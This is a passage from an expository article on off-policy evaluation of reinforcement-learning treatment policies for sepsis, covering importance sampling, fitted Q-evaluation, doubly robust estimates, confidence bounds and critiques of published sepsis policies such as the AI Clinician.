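Thomas gives an abstract example of what happens without support, which can be put in medical terms. Suppose a candidate policy chooses between treatments A and B with equal probability. Everyone who receives A dies, everyone who receives B survives, and doctors have only ever given B. The candidate's true survival rate is 50%, but the weighted estimate is 100%, however many records there are. Ordinary importance sampling gives every patient a weight of 0.5, so its estimate is 50%. Thomas proves that when rewards are never negative, a lack of support can't push the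 ordinary estimate above the true value on average, but this guarantee doesn't cover the weighted estimate.

The average weight is a useful check because it should be close to 1 when the candidate has support and there are enough records. It is 0.5 in this example and 2,080 / 2,000 = 1.04 in the worked example.

Gottesman and colleagues found a similar problem when they evaluated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. One weighted method ranked this policy above all the others they tested, including the doctors' own. Only patients who had received neither treatment matched the policy, and they were at lower risk to begin with. The records could not show what would happen to the sickest patients without treatment.

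When support fails, the safest response is to change the policy. Analysts can limit it to treatments that doctors have often tried for similar patients, or leave the decision to the doctor where there are too few records. Adjusting the estimated probabilities does not make up for having too few records. For example, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes an analysis that sets a minimum of 0.0001 for the estimated probability that doctors would choose a treatment. This prevents division by zero, but a single decision at that minimum could multiply a patient's weight by 10,000.

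A policy can have support and still have too few matching patients. The effective sample size measures this:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the worked example, the effective sample size is (130 × 16)² / (130 × 16²) = 130. Unequal weights reduce it. If one of the 130 patients had a weight of 160 instead of 16, it would fall to about 84, because that patient's survival or death would influence the result so much. Gottesman and colleagues use the term simply for the number of patients with a non-zero weight.

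Analysts can raise the effective sample size by collecting more records or by choosing a candidate closer to current practice. Gottesman and colleagues also suggest policies that allow more than one treatment in each condition. Suppose a mixed policy follows the worked example's candidate at half of all decisions and current practice at the rest. The effective sample size would rise from about 125 to about 650 with two decisions, and from 2 to about 120 with five. With 13 decisions, it would still be only about 1. The estimate would apply only to the mixed policy, so the hospital could not use it to justify following the original candidate every time.

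A reasonable effective sample size does not guarantee a good estimate, because the most important patients may be missing from the records. In another of Thomas's grid experiments, one sequence of moves would occur about half the time under the new policy, but had a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷ under the policy that produced the records. That sequence accounted for more than half of the new policy's value, and it never appeared in the records. The weights in such a sample may include no extreme values, but their average will be well below 1.

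### Weighting each reward separately

Ordinary importance sampling applies one weight, covering every decision, to all of a patient's rewards. But a treatment on day five can't affect what happened on day two. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward using only the decisions up to that point. If ρ₁ is the ratio of treatment probabilities at the first decision, ρ₂ the ratio at the second and so on, the estimate is the average over patients of

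ρ₁*r*₁ + ρ₁ρ₂*r*₂ + ρ₁ρ₂ρ₃*r*₃ + …

This method also needs support and correct treatment probabilities, but it uses more of the data when rewards arrive during treatment. In Thomas's grid task, it reduced the largest individual estimate from 68 to 1.6. If the worked example also gave a reward for being alive at the second decision, about 500 patients, instead of 125, would help to estimate that part of the value. When survival at the end is the only reward, the method gives the same 0.864 as before.

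Analysts can use weighted averages here too, but they have to calculate one for each step. Thomas shows that an earlier version, which divided by the sum of the weights from all the steps, gives the wrong answer even with unlimited records. If the candidate policy is identical to current practice and treatment lasts five steps, that version gives a fifth of the true value.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

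Importance sampling gives no weight to 1,870 of the 2,000 patients, but a patient who received the recommended treatment at only one decision still provides some evidence about that decision. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) introduced fitted Q-evaluation, which uses this evidence.

The method estimates a function Q(*s*, *a*), the total future reward for a patient in state *s* who receives treatment *a* now and follows the candidate policy afterwards. It has four steps:

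1. Start with any guess for Q.
2. For each recorded decision, add the reward that followed to the current prediction of Q for the patient's next state, assuming that the patient receives the candidate's treatment there.
3. Fit a model that predicts these totals from the recorded states and treatments.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions settle.

The candidate's estimated value is the average prediction for patients in their starting states, assuming that they receive the candidate's first treatment.

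Suppose that everyone in the worked example starts in the same condition and has either improved or not by the second decision. About 500 patients received the recommended second treatment, whatever their first treatment had been. Among them, 92% of those who had improved survived, as did 70% of those who had not. Another group of about 500, which partly overlaps with this one, received the recommended first treatment, and 60% of them improved. The estimated survival rate under the candidate is therefore

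0.6 × 92% + 0.4 × 70% = 83.2%.

About 875 patients contribute to this estimate, compared with 130 for importance sampling.

Using this extra information requires a strong assumption, that the recorded state contains everything from the past that affects later survival. Suppose the recommended first treatment damages the kidneys, but the analysts recorded only whether patients had improved. If most patients who received the recommended second treatment had a different first treatment, their kidneys were healthier, and the model would overestimate survival under the candidate policy. Importance sampling avoids this error because it uses only patients who received both recommended treatments.

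The model must also be accurate for the treatments that the candidate policy recommends. Where doctors rarely gave those treatments, the model extrapolates, and its estimates may look as precise as any others. Jiang and Li warn in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) that the resulting bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

In *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) split sepsis patients into two groups and used the records of one to estimate the average reward in the other, which they already knew. When the split was random, so that both groups had received similar treatment, their model of future rewards had a mean squared error of 0.18. When the second group contained only patients who had never received vasopressors, the error was 3.87. A model's accuracy near current practice is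 therefore weak evidence that it will be accurate for a policy that departs from it.

### Why a learning algorithm overestimates its own policy

Many learning algorithms use a closely related method, fitted Q-iteration. Le and colleagues explain that the two methods differ mainly in step 2. Fitted Q-iteration uses whichever next treatment has the best predicted result, while fitted Q-evaluation uses the one chosen by the fixed policy.

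Suppose four treatments all have a true survival rate of 80%, and each estimate has an independent standard error of five percentage points. The highest of the four estimates will average about 85%. The algorithm uses this inflated figure as the future reward when it evaluates the previous decision, where it again picks the highest estimate, so the errors can build up over a long course of treatment.

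Keeping the policy fixed removes this repeated selection, but analysts still need held-out patients, even if they fit a separate model for the evaluation. The 2026 sepsis analysis fits its evaluation models separately from the model that helps select treatments, and averages three of them for each policy. Averaging reduces the error from random differences between the models, but not any error they share.

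### Combining weights with a model

A doubly robust estimate starts with a model's prediction for every patient, then corrects it using the patients whose actual treatment matched the policy. Jiang and Li extended this older statistical idea to sequences of decisions.

For the worked example, we can treat the two treatments as a single choice. Suppose that a model predicts 85% survival under the candidate for every patient. It would predict 110.5 survivors among the 130 matching patients, but only 108 survived. The correction is

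16 × (108 – 110.5) / 2,000 = –0.02,

so the doubly robust estimate is 0.85 – 0.02 = 0.83. A much worse model that predicted 70% survival would expect 91 survivors. The correction would then be +0.136 and the estimate 0.836. The two models disagree by 15 percentage points, but the corrected estimates differ by less than one.

For a longer sequence, the calculation works backwards and makes a correction at each decision:

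Dₜ = V̂(*s*ₜ) + ρₜ × (*r*ₜ + Dₜ₊₁ – Q̂(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)).

Here V̂(*s*ₜ) is the model's prediction for a patient who follows the candidate policy from that point, Q̂(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) is its prediction for the treatment the patient received, and D is zero after the last decision. The estimate is the average of D₁ over all patients.

The estimate is called "doubly robust" because, given enough records, it approaches the true value if either the treatment probabilities or the model is correct. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too. With correct probabilities, the method can be unbiased, like ordinary importance sampling, but much more precise. In the worked example, using the model that predicts 85% would reduce the standard error from 0.081 to about 0.034.

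However, a model can't remove the randomness in which patients live or die, and large weights still magnify it. With two matching patients, the correction would be almost useless. Thomas and Brunskill propose dividing by the sum of the weights here as well, which adds some bias but reduces variance. When Gottesman and colleagues tried this on their sepsis records, the learned policy appeared to do better than the doctors, but the advantage disappeared with a weighted method that used no model. They explain that the model had overestimated how well the policy would do, and that this error carried over into the doubly robust estimate.

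*DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in intensive care, combines doubly robust estimation with a fitted Q-evaluation model for each policy. It converts the estimated values into death rates using the relationship between estimated value and actual deaths among patients treated by doctors. This conversion assumes that the relationship stays the same under a new policy.

### When doctors' probabilities are also estimates

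The worked example assumes that doctors choose the recommended treatment one time in four. Analysts actually have to estimate this probability from the records, and the errors multiply across decisions. If they estimated it as 0.20 at each decision, the weight would be 25 and the ordinary estimate would be 135%. If they estimated it as 0.30, the weight would be about 11 and the ordinary estimate would be 60%.

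The weighted estimate would remain 0.831 in both cases, because an error that is the same for every patient cancels out. Errors that depend on severity do not. Suppose that 80 of the matching patients had mild illness, of whom 75 survived, and 50 had severe illness, of whom 33 survived. If analysts estimated the probability correctly for mild cases but as 0.20 for severe ones, the weighted estimate would be

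(75 × 16 + 33 × 25) / (80 × 16 + 50 × 25) = 0.80,

and the candidate's apparent advantage would disappear. If they used 0.30 for severe cases, the estimate would be 0.85.

Raghu and colleagues found similar sensitivity in a simulated navigation task with 15 steps, where an average error of 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could change the estimated value by more than 50%. They then compared ways of estimating which treatments doctors choose for sepsis. For the sickest patients, a neural network assigned about 43% of the probability to the wrong treatments, compared with 20% for a simpler method based on what doctors had done for the most similar patients. The comparison favours the simpler method somewhat, because the researchers also used similar patients to define the correct answer. But importance sampling was also more accurate with the simpler method when they tested it on average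 rewards they already knew.

*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) found that estimating the treatment probabilities from the same records often gives a more accurate result than using the true ones. In the worked example, doctors had a 6.25% chance of giving both recommended treatments, so 125 of the 2,000 patients were expected to receive them, but 130 did, or 6.5%. Using 6.5% lowers each weight from 16 to about 15.4, which corrects for the five extra patients and makes the ordinary estimate 0.831, the same as the weighted one.

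This benefit depends on a suitable model of doctors' choices. A very flexible model can fit chance patterns in the records and produce erratic weights. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) shows that including more of a patient's history in the model reduces variance in large samples but increases bias in small ones. A hospital with few matching patients therefore may not get a better estimate from a more detailed model.

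### When the estimates agree

In the worked example, weighted importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimation all give a survival rate of about 83%. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because the methods have different weaknesses. Of the first two, a few extreme weights would distort only importance sampling, and a poor summary of the patient's condition could distort only fitted Q-evaluation. If two of the estimates had been 83% and 95%, analysts would need to find out why they differed before using either.

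Agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies would be. The weighted and doubly robust estimates rely on the same 130 matching patients, so if those patients were lucky, both will be too high. Zhao recommends treating agreement as a diagnostic check and still examining the assumptions that the methods share. For example, all three methods assume no unrecorded confounding. If there is some, it could make all three estimates too high by a similar amount, and they would still agree.

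## Deciding whether the estimate is strong enough

Estimated survival under the candidate policy is about 83%, three points above current practice. A hospital that adopted any policy whose estimate exceeded the baseline would adopt this one. It would also adopt a policy exactly as good as current practice half the time. With the worked example's standard error of 0.033, it would adopt a policy with a true survival rate of 78% about 27% of the time.

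A hospital can control this risk by comparing the baseline with a lower confidence bound instead of the estimate itself. The bound is the estimate minus an allowance for chance, set so that the bound exceeds the true value with probability at most δ. If the hospital approves only policies whose bound is at least 0.80, it meets the safety criterion, and the chance of approving the 78% policy falls to 1.2%. However, the size of the allowance depends heavily on how it is calculated.

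### Four lower bounds for the worked example

Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest method with a strict guarantee. It applies to the average of *n* independent numbers that all lie between 0 and *b*:

lower bound = average – *b* × √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

For the ordinary importance sampling estimate, the numbers are the patients' weighted rewards. Each of the 108 matching survivors has a value of 16 and everyone else has a value of 0, so *b* is 16. With 2,000 patients and δ = 0.05, the bound is

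0.864 – 16 × √(3.00 / 4,000) ≈ 0.43.

The bound is so low because the formula must hold for any set of numbers between 0 and 16, including the most variable one possible. That set would have a variance of 64, while the variance in the records is about 13. A second inequality, called empirical Bernstein, uses the observed variance *s*²:

lower bound = average – √(2 ln(2/δ) *s*² / *n*) – 7*b* ln(2/δ) / (3(*n* – 1)).

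This gives 0.864 – 0.220 – 0.069, or about 0.58.

If we assume that the estimate's chance error follows a bell curve (a normal approximation), the lower bound is the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors. For the ordinary estimate, this is 0.864 − 1.645 × 0.081 ≈ 0.73. For the weighted estimate, which uses only the 130 matching patients, it is 0.831 − 1.645 × 0.033 ≈ 0.78.

| Method | Lower bound at δ = 0.05 | Records needed if the estimate stayed at 0.83 |
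|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, ordinary estimate | 0.43 | 426,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein, ordinary estimate | 0.58 | 112,000 |
| Normal approximation, ordinary estimate | 0.73 | 38,000 |
| Normal approximation, 130 matching patients | 0.78 | 6,800 |

None of the bounds reaches 0.80, so the candidate fails and doctors continue with current practice. The candidate is still estimated to be better, but 2,000 records are too few to rule out that it is worse.

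Even 6,800 records might not be enough. If the candidate policy's true survival rate were 83%, the new estimate would fall below 83% about half the time, and the policy would fail again. The hospital would need about 15,500 records for an 80% chance of passing.

The last method in the table would give a bound of 0.80 at about 83% confidence, so the candidate would have passed if the hospital had chosen δ = 0.18. Changing δ after seeing the result would defeat its purpose, because any estimate above the baseline passes at some δ below 0.5. Thomas does recommend plotting the lower bound for every confidence level, so that users can see how large a loss remains plausible. In the worked example, the bound at 99% confidence is 0.75. The confidence level for each bound on the plot applies to that bound alone, not to all of them at once.

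These calculations treat the baseline as known, as Thomas and colleagues do, although in their experiments they set it to an estimate of the starting policy's performance. A hospital also has only an estimate of survival under current practice. With 4,000 past patients, the upper confidence bound on that estimate is about 0.81. If the candidate's lower bound had to exceed 0.81, the hospital would need about 15,300 records instead of 6,800. Each bound could also be wrong 5% of the time, so the total risk of error would be up to 10%. Testing the difference between the two survival rates directly needs fewer records than comparing the bounds, about 7,700 if the errors in the two estimates are independent.

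### When a few patients could have enormous weights

Hoeffding's inequality depends on the largest weight that could occur, even if no patient in the records has it. Suppose doctors would give one unusual kind of patient the recommended treatment only 1% of the time at each decision. The largest possible weight would then be 10,000, and the formula would subtract 274 from a survival rate that cannot exceed 1.

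Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive a bound for this situation, which Thomas later named the collapsed upper tail inequality. It works in three steps:

1. Use a small part of the test records to choose a threshold, *c*.
2. In the remaining records, replace every weighted reward above *c* with *c*.
3. Apply the empirical Bernstein formula to the result, with *c* in place of *b*.

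Reducing the largest values can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the reduced average is also a lower bound on the original one. This bound no longer depends on the largest possible weight. The formula subtracts too much if *c* is too high, and step 2 removes too much of the policy's real value if it is too low. Choosing *c* and calculating the bound must use separate records, because the formula requires a threshold fixed in advance.

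Thomas and colleagues tested the new bound on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. Across 100,000 simulated attempts, the average weighted reward was 0.191. The largest weighted reward in the data was about 316, but in principle one could have exceeded a billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of –5,831,000 and empirical Bernstein gave –129,703, although the value being estimated cannot be below zero. The new bound was 0.154, with the best threshold at around 100.

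The method helps when a few patients could have far larger weights than the rest. It doesn't help in the worked example, where all the matching survivors have a weighted reward of 16, so the best threshold is 16 and the bound is at most 0.58.

These bounds are called exact because they don't assume a particular distribution of rewards. They still assume that patients' results are independent, that future patients will resemble past ones and that the treatment probabilities are correct. In Thomas's setting, each record comes with the policy that produced it, so the probabilities are known. Hospital analysts have to estimate them. Errors in those estimates can make an exact bound too high, and so can confounding.

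### Approximate bounds and how often they fail

Thomas also considers two approximate methods. Student's t-test is similar to the normal approximation in the worked example and assumes that the average of the weighted rewards follows a bell curve. The bootstrap draws 2,000 new sets of patients at random from the existing records, allowing repeats within each set, and recalculates the estimate for each one. It uses the spread of these estimates to set the lower bound, with corrections for bias and skew. It assumes that the variation between these artificial samples resembles the variation between real ones.

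Thomas compared the methods' error rates by drawing numbers from a skewed distribution with a known average and calculating 95% lower bounds in a million trials. A bound was wrong if it was above the true average, which should happen at most 5% of the time. The exact bounds were never wrong. The t-test's bounds were wrong less than 5% of the time in small samples, and their error rate approached 5% as the samples grew. The bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%. When he evaluated policies in simulated tasks, the exact bounds were almost never wrong, and the approximate ones usually had error rates of about 5%.

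The main exception was the bootstrap with a weighted estimate. Its error rate was far above 5% when the new policy was worse than current practice and there were few records, because weighted estimates are biased towards current practice in small samples. Thomas argues that this matters little when the aim is to beat current practice, because the bound was seldom above the value of both policies. His argument is weaker if the hospital allows a non-inferiority margin. With a margin of two percentage points, the new policy can pass without looking better than current practice, so the bias could be enough to approve a harmful policy.

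Approximate bounds can also fail badly when very few patients match. In the five-decision version of the worked example, only about two patients would match the candidate. If both survived, their outcomes would not vary, so the normal approximation would subtract nothing from the weighted estimate and give a lower bound of 100%. A policy with a true survival rate of 50% would pass this way a quarter of the time. Hoeffding's inequality would give a useless bound of about –27, but the policy would not pass. Analysts who use an approximate method should therefore set a minimum effective sample size in advance.

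With enough matching patients, there is a reasonable case for using approximate bounds. Thomas points out that medical researchers already rely on the bootstrap, although their studies seldom give one patient thousands of times the weight of another. He also argues that if conditions change over time, assuming a bell curve may cause less error than assuming that the future resembles the past. In the worked example, a hospital would gain little by requiring 426,000 records to guard against chance if confounding could still inflate the estimate by several points.

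### Choosing a policy and testing it once

Thomas uses the lower bound in an algorithm called safe policy improvement:

1. Split the records into a search part and a test part.
2. For each policy under consideration, use the search part to predict its value and the lower bound it would get from the test part.
3. Among the policies with a predicted bound at or above the baseline, choose the one with the highest predicted value. If there are none, choose the policy with the highest predicted bound.
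4. Calculate the chosen policy's lower bound from the test part.
5. If that bound is at or above the baseline, return the policy. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found" and keep current practice.

The safety guarantee comes from the last two steps. Analysts could choose the candidate with any learning method, or even ask a doctor to write it, and the test would still limit the risk of approving a bad policy. A poor candidate only makes the algorithm more likely to return no policy.

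The predicted bound matters in step 3 because the policy with the highest estimate may be impossible to confirm. Suppose policy A has a predicted survival rate of 86% and would match 40 patients in the test part, while policy B has a predicted rate of 84% and would match 600. Under the normal approximation, the predicted lower bounds are about 77% for A and 82% for B, so the algorithm would choose B even though A has the higher predicted rate.

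Thomas and colleagues ran this procedure on Mountain Car, aiming to do at least as well as a mediocre starting policy. With records of 50 attempts, the version with the exact bound never changed the policy. With 900, it found improvements. With 5,000, the exact and approximate versions all found an optimal policy.

### Why the test patients can be used only once

Suppose the candidate fails with a lower bound of 0.78, and the analysts look through the 130 matching patients to find out why. They notice that 8 of the 20 patients with a certain blood result died. They change the recommendation for this group and find 20 similar patients who received the newly recommended treatment, of whom 17 survived. The revised policy still matches 130 patients, but 113 of them survived instead of 108, so its lower bound rises to 0.82 and it passes.

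The first treatment may have harmed this group, but the deaths may also have been bad luck. If the true death rate was 17%, eight or more deaths among 20 patients would happen about once in 80 times. Analysts who looked through 50 separate groups would have nearly an even chance of finding at least one such cluster. Removing an unlucky group that the analysts found in the test records improves the revised policy's estimate, and the formula for the lower bound doesn't allow for that search. The analysts need new patients to test the revision.

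Information from the test records can also leak into the choice of candidate policy even when nobody looks at individual patients. Thomas describes a version of his algorithm that repeatedly improves a policy and collects new records under it. Each test result influences which policy collects the next records, and those records influence the next candidate. If the algorithm reuses old test records in later tests, the new candidate depends slightly on the data used to test it, so the strict guarantee no longer applies. Thomas still prefers to reuse them because he expects the bias to be small and the extra data to be valuable.

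The results so far support him, at least in simple tasks. Thomas and colleagues measured how often this version wrongly approved a policy. They allowed an error rate of 5%, but found no errors in a grid-crossing task or an advertising task, and rates below 0.6% in Mountain Car. The advertising result comes from only ten trials. Error rates may also have been low partly because few bad candidates reached the test. These results don't apply when analysts search the test records for ways to improve a failed policy, which can introduce a much larger bias.

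Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, avoid reusing test records by requesting new ones in every round. Their method keeps all earlier training records, improves the policy, calculates a bootstrap lower bound from the new test records and repeats until a policy passes. The new records protect each test from bias due to reuse, but the risk of passing a policy that is worse than the baseline still adds up over the rounds, and reaches 40% if ten candidates in a row are just below the baseline.

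Hospitals can limit the total risk by planning the number of tests in advance and dividing δ among them. With ten tests and a total risk of 5%, each test would use δ = 0.005. A candidate with the worked example's standard error would then need an estimated survival rate of about 88.5% to pass, instead of 85.4%. Because each additional planned test raises the rate needed to pass, it is usually better to test one well-chosen candidate.

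### Thomas's advertising experiment

Thomas introduced his definition of safety with a medical example, but none of the experiments in his dissertation were medical. He used a grid-crossing task, Mountain Car and a simulation of online advertising. The advertising experiment is the closest to a practical application.

The simulator was based on data from a large company's website. At each of ten visits, a policy used ten facts about the user to choose between two groups of advertisements, and each click earned a reward of 1. Thomas generated records of 100,000 users. His model of the company's current policy chose the advertisements for 90% of them, and the other 10% saw advertisements chosen at random.

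Under the current policy, users clicked on 0.432% of visits. The collapsed upper tail inequality gave a 95% lower bound of 0.447% for a new policy's click rate, at least 3% above the current rate, so the new policy passed. The weighted estimate was 0.484%, an improvement of 12%. In a simulation of two million users, the new policy's click rate was 0.496%, about 15% better than the current policy's.

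Thomas and colleagues needed far more records in an earlier advertising experiment with data from another company. Each user could make up to 20 visits, and the new policy was about 12% better than the old one. The lower bound showed no improvement until they had records of two million users. With five million, it showed an improvement of about 5%.

Both experiments had advantages that hospitals lack. Software chose the advertisements, so the researchers knew the exact probability of each choice. Each step had only two options, and the simulated users had no unrecorded illness that could influence both the choice and the result. By contrast, the sepsis data used by Gottesman and colleagues covered 19,275 patients, with 25 possible treatments and an average of 13 decisions per stay. The advertising results show that strict guarantees are possible with enough suitable records, but a typical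 hospital may not have enough.

### Staying close to current practice

Policies closer to current practice match more of the recorded patients, so when records are scarce, Thomas and colleagues limit the search to mixtures of the current policy β and a new policy π:

mixture = λπ + (1 – λ)β.

If doctors give a treatment 40% of the time and λ is 0.5, the mixture must give it between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm chooses λ by repeatedly learning a policy from most of the search records and checking it on the rest. In Mountain Car, this reduced the number of recorded attempts needed for a safe improvement from 900 to 400.

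In the worked example, the half-and-half mixture has an effective sample size of about 650. If its estimated survival rate were 81.5%, its lower bound would be about 79%. The mixture would still fail, but by less than the original candidate, even though its estimated benefit is half as large.

Other methods restrict the new policy more when there is less evidence about a treatment. *Baseline bootstrapping* counts how often doctors gave each treatment in each condition. Where the count is below a chosen threshold, the new policy must give the treatment exactly as often as doctors do. Elsewhere, it can choose whichever treatment looks best. The method is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap.

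Suppose that the records contain 1,000 decisions for patients in the same condition:

| Treatment | Times given | Observed survival | Share under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 80% | 0% |
| B | 340 | 84% | 99% |
| C | 150 | 78% | 0% |
| D | 10 | 100% | 1% |

With a threshold of 50, the new policy still gives treatment D to only 1% of patients, even though all ten patients who received it survived, and moves everyone else to B. An algorithm that chose the treatment with the highest observed survival rate would give D to everyone based on those ten patients.

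Baseline bootstrapping comes with a proof that, with high probability, the new policy is worse than current practice by no more than a certain amount. This limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the threshold, so halving the limit takes four times as many records of each treatment. A hospital that used a low threshold for practical reasons would get a cautious policy, but the limit could be too large to be useful. The proof also assumes that the recorded conditions capture everything relevant about the patient.

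*Conservative Q-learning* lowers the estimated value of treatments that the new policy would use much more often than doctors do. In the simplest case, for a policy that always gives one treatment, it subtracts

α × (1/*p* – 1),

where *p* is how often doctors gave that treatment and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose α is 0.002. A treatment with 90% observed survival that doctors gave 1% of the time would have its value reduced from 0.90 to about 0.70. One with 82% survival that they gave half the time would keep a value of about 0.82, and the algorithm would prefer it.

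Under certain mathematical conditions, this penalty makes the algorithm underestimate its policy's value, which counteracts the usual overestimation. The low estimate is not a lower confidence bound, because analysts choose α, often by trial and error, and the penalty does not correspond to a particular δ. Analysts still need to test the resulting policy on held-out patients.

Limiting each treatment separately can also miss problems that develop over several decisions. Doctors may often give slightly less fluid than usual at a single step. A policy that did so at all 13 steps of a stay could leave patients in a condition that rarely appears in the records, even though each choice was common.

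*Offline guarded safe reinforcement learning* (OGSRL), a method proposed in 2025, addresses this by restricting the patient's whole course of treatment. It learns a model of how patients respond and limits the policy to combinations of condition and treatment that resemble those in the records. It also limits a safety cost, which represents medical knowledge about dangerous physiological states, because a treatment can be common in the records and still be harmful. The method has theoretical guarantees that the policy will respect these limits and come close to the best policy the records can support. These guarantees depend on an accurate model and well-chosen limits, and even that best policy may not be better than current practice by enough to detect.

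Abdelwahed and colleagues report that methods that keep a policy close to the recorded one have generally done better in practice than methods based only on estimates of uncertainty. Imitating past decisions also works well when experts made them. Imitation is the most cautious option, but it leaves little room for improvement and reproduces doctors' mistakes along with their good decisions.

None of these methods corrects for confounding. Rhee used conservative Q-learning in the Korean stroke study, and the learned policy still appeared to improve on doctors until Rhee removed the effect of patients' baseline prognosis. A treatment can look better only because healthier patients received it. Doctors may still have given it thousands of times, and a method that favors treatments with many records will then recommend it more often.

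## How published sepsis policies measure up

Sepsis has become the usual test case for learning treatment policies from records. It kills more than 270,000 people a year in the United States (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*). Doctors treat it in steps, adjusting fluids and vasopressors as the patient responds, and their choices differ enough for an algorithm to compare the results. Intensive care units record vital signs and treatments around the clock, and databases such as MIMIC-III make these records available to researchers.

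Most of the policies described here were learned from some MIMIC-III patients and tested on others. Even if a team keeps its test patients separate, it usually starts from methods that earlier teams found to work on the same database. A good result on held-out MIMIC-III patients is therefore weaker evidence than the same result on patients nobody has studied before.

### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, the best-known policy of this kind. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes its design. The algorithm grouped patients with similar measurements into clusters and treated each cluster as one state. Every four hours it chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward was +100 for a patient who survived for 90 days and –100 for one who did not. The researchers estimated the policy's value with weighted importance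 sampling. They concluded that the model's treatments were on average better than those of human doctors, according to *OVISS*, in which The Bottom Line, a website that appraises intensive-care research, reviews a later sepsis study.

Many later studies copied this design. Luo and colleagues reused most of the data preparation but left the fluid given during the same four hours out of the patient's recorded state. That fluid is part of the decision the policy is supposed to make, so including it in the state is another form of the timing error described earlier.

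Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, published their critique in the same year. They tested their own policy rather than the AI Clinician, but used the same database, step length, treatment options and type of reward. Only 25 of their 3,855 test patients had received everything the policy recommended, as described in the section on estimation, and their other experiments raise further doubts.

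Researchers sorted patients into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated the process with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to 14%. A patient's recommended dose therefore depended largely on arbitrary choices in the clustering. If the different doses worked equally well, this would matter less, but a learned policy would also offer little benefit.

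Gottesman and colleagues also examined a popular argument that a policy works. Researchers plot the death rate against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose doctors gave. The curve tends to be U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where doctors and the policy agreed. A policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody produced the same shape, so this shape is weak evidence that following a policy saves lives. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

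This happens because most of the recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest doses doctors gave. If a very sick patient received 1 unit, the gap is close to 1 whether the policy recommended 0, 0.02 or 0.05 units. The plot mostly reflects the fact that sicker patients receive more of the drug and die more often.

Luo and colleagues cite this critique, and one that Jeter and colleagues published in 2019, as reasons to reassess the field. In 2026, Tao, Qin and colleagues tested the AI Clinician's method more directly in *Delphi*, where they compared it with their own method. On 4,189 held-out MIMIC-III patients, the AI Clinician's weighted importance sampling estimate looked good, at 0.944, but four other estimates were negative or close to zero. Three came from versions of the same estimator that resampled the patients, capped the weights or did both, and the fourth came from a doubly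 robust estimator. If the policy improved survival, such small changes to the calculation should not have removed the benefit. However, Tao and colleagues had a rival method to promote, and their version of the AI Clinician may differ from the 2018 original.

### When random treatment beats the doctors

An evaluation method that rates random treatment above doctors' care cannot provide good evidence that a learned policy is better than doctors. Luo and colleagues tested for this problem by comparing ten policies using nine measures, three rewards and 13 groups of patients, in 17,550 evaluations. Four policies came from reinforcement learning, and a fifth from a model trained to imitate doctors. The other five were simple baselines, such as choosing doses at random, always giving the maximum or never giving either drug.

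One of the rewards was based on NEWS2, a score hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse. A patient lost between 0 and 1 point at each step, depending on the score, and another point for dying. The best possible total was therefore 0, and patients treated by doctors averaged –4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Same, with resampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random doses | –3.84 | –4.40 | –0.35 |
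| No drugs | –4.58 | –5.76 | –1.55 |
| Maximum doses | –4.62 | –4.81 | –0.19 |
| Imitating doctors | –4.22 | –4.62 | –0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | –3.79 | –3.88 | –0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | –4.10 | –4.48 | –0.71 |

Random doses appear better than the doctors' treatment when evaluated by weighted importance sampling, and almost as good as the best reinforcement learning policy, a deep Q-network. Another simple baseline scored –3.78, slightly higher than both. With the patients resampled, random doses still scored as well as the doctors' treatment, but no better.

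The doubly robust estimates are even less believable. Under them, every policy in the table scores far above the doctors, including the policy of giving no drugs. The score of –0.19 for maximum doses would mean that patients were at almost no risk throughout their stay. The policy that imitates doctors should score close to their –4.39, but it scores –0.36. An error that large could hide any real difference between the policies.

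Luo and colleagues trace part of the problem to the model that estimated the probabilities of doctors' choices. Its errors were largest for unusual treatments, which also receive the largest weights. The researchers tried to correct the probabilities with a standard method called calibration, but this produced more probabilities near zero and made the largest weights even larger. Under each of the three rewards, some simple baselines still scored above the doctors.

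The ranking of the algorithms also depended on the reward. The deep Q-network did best most often when the reward was based on NEWS2. When it was based on organ failure, imitating doctors did best more often than any of the reinforcement learning policies. When it was based only on survival, conservative Q-learning did best most often, and the learned policies generally scored above the simple baselines.

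Luo and colleagues see a promising sign in one group, patients whose risk fell quickly but fluctuated. Conservative Q-learning scored –1.90 in this group and doctors scored –3.41, but random doses also scored better than doctors, at –3.14. Membership in the group depends on how patients fared during treatment, so a doctor choosing the first dose could not know which patients belonged to it.

### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

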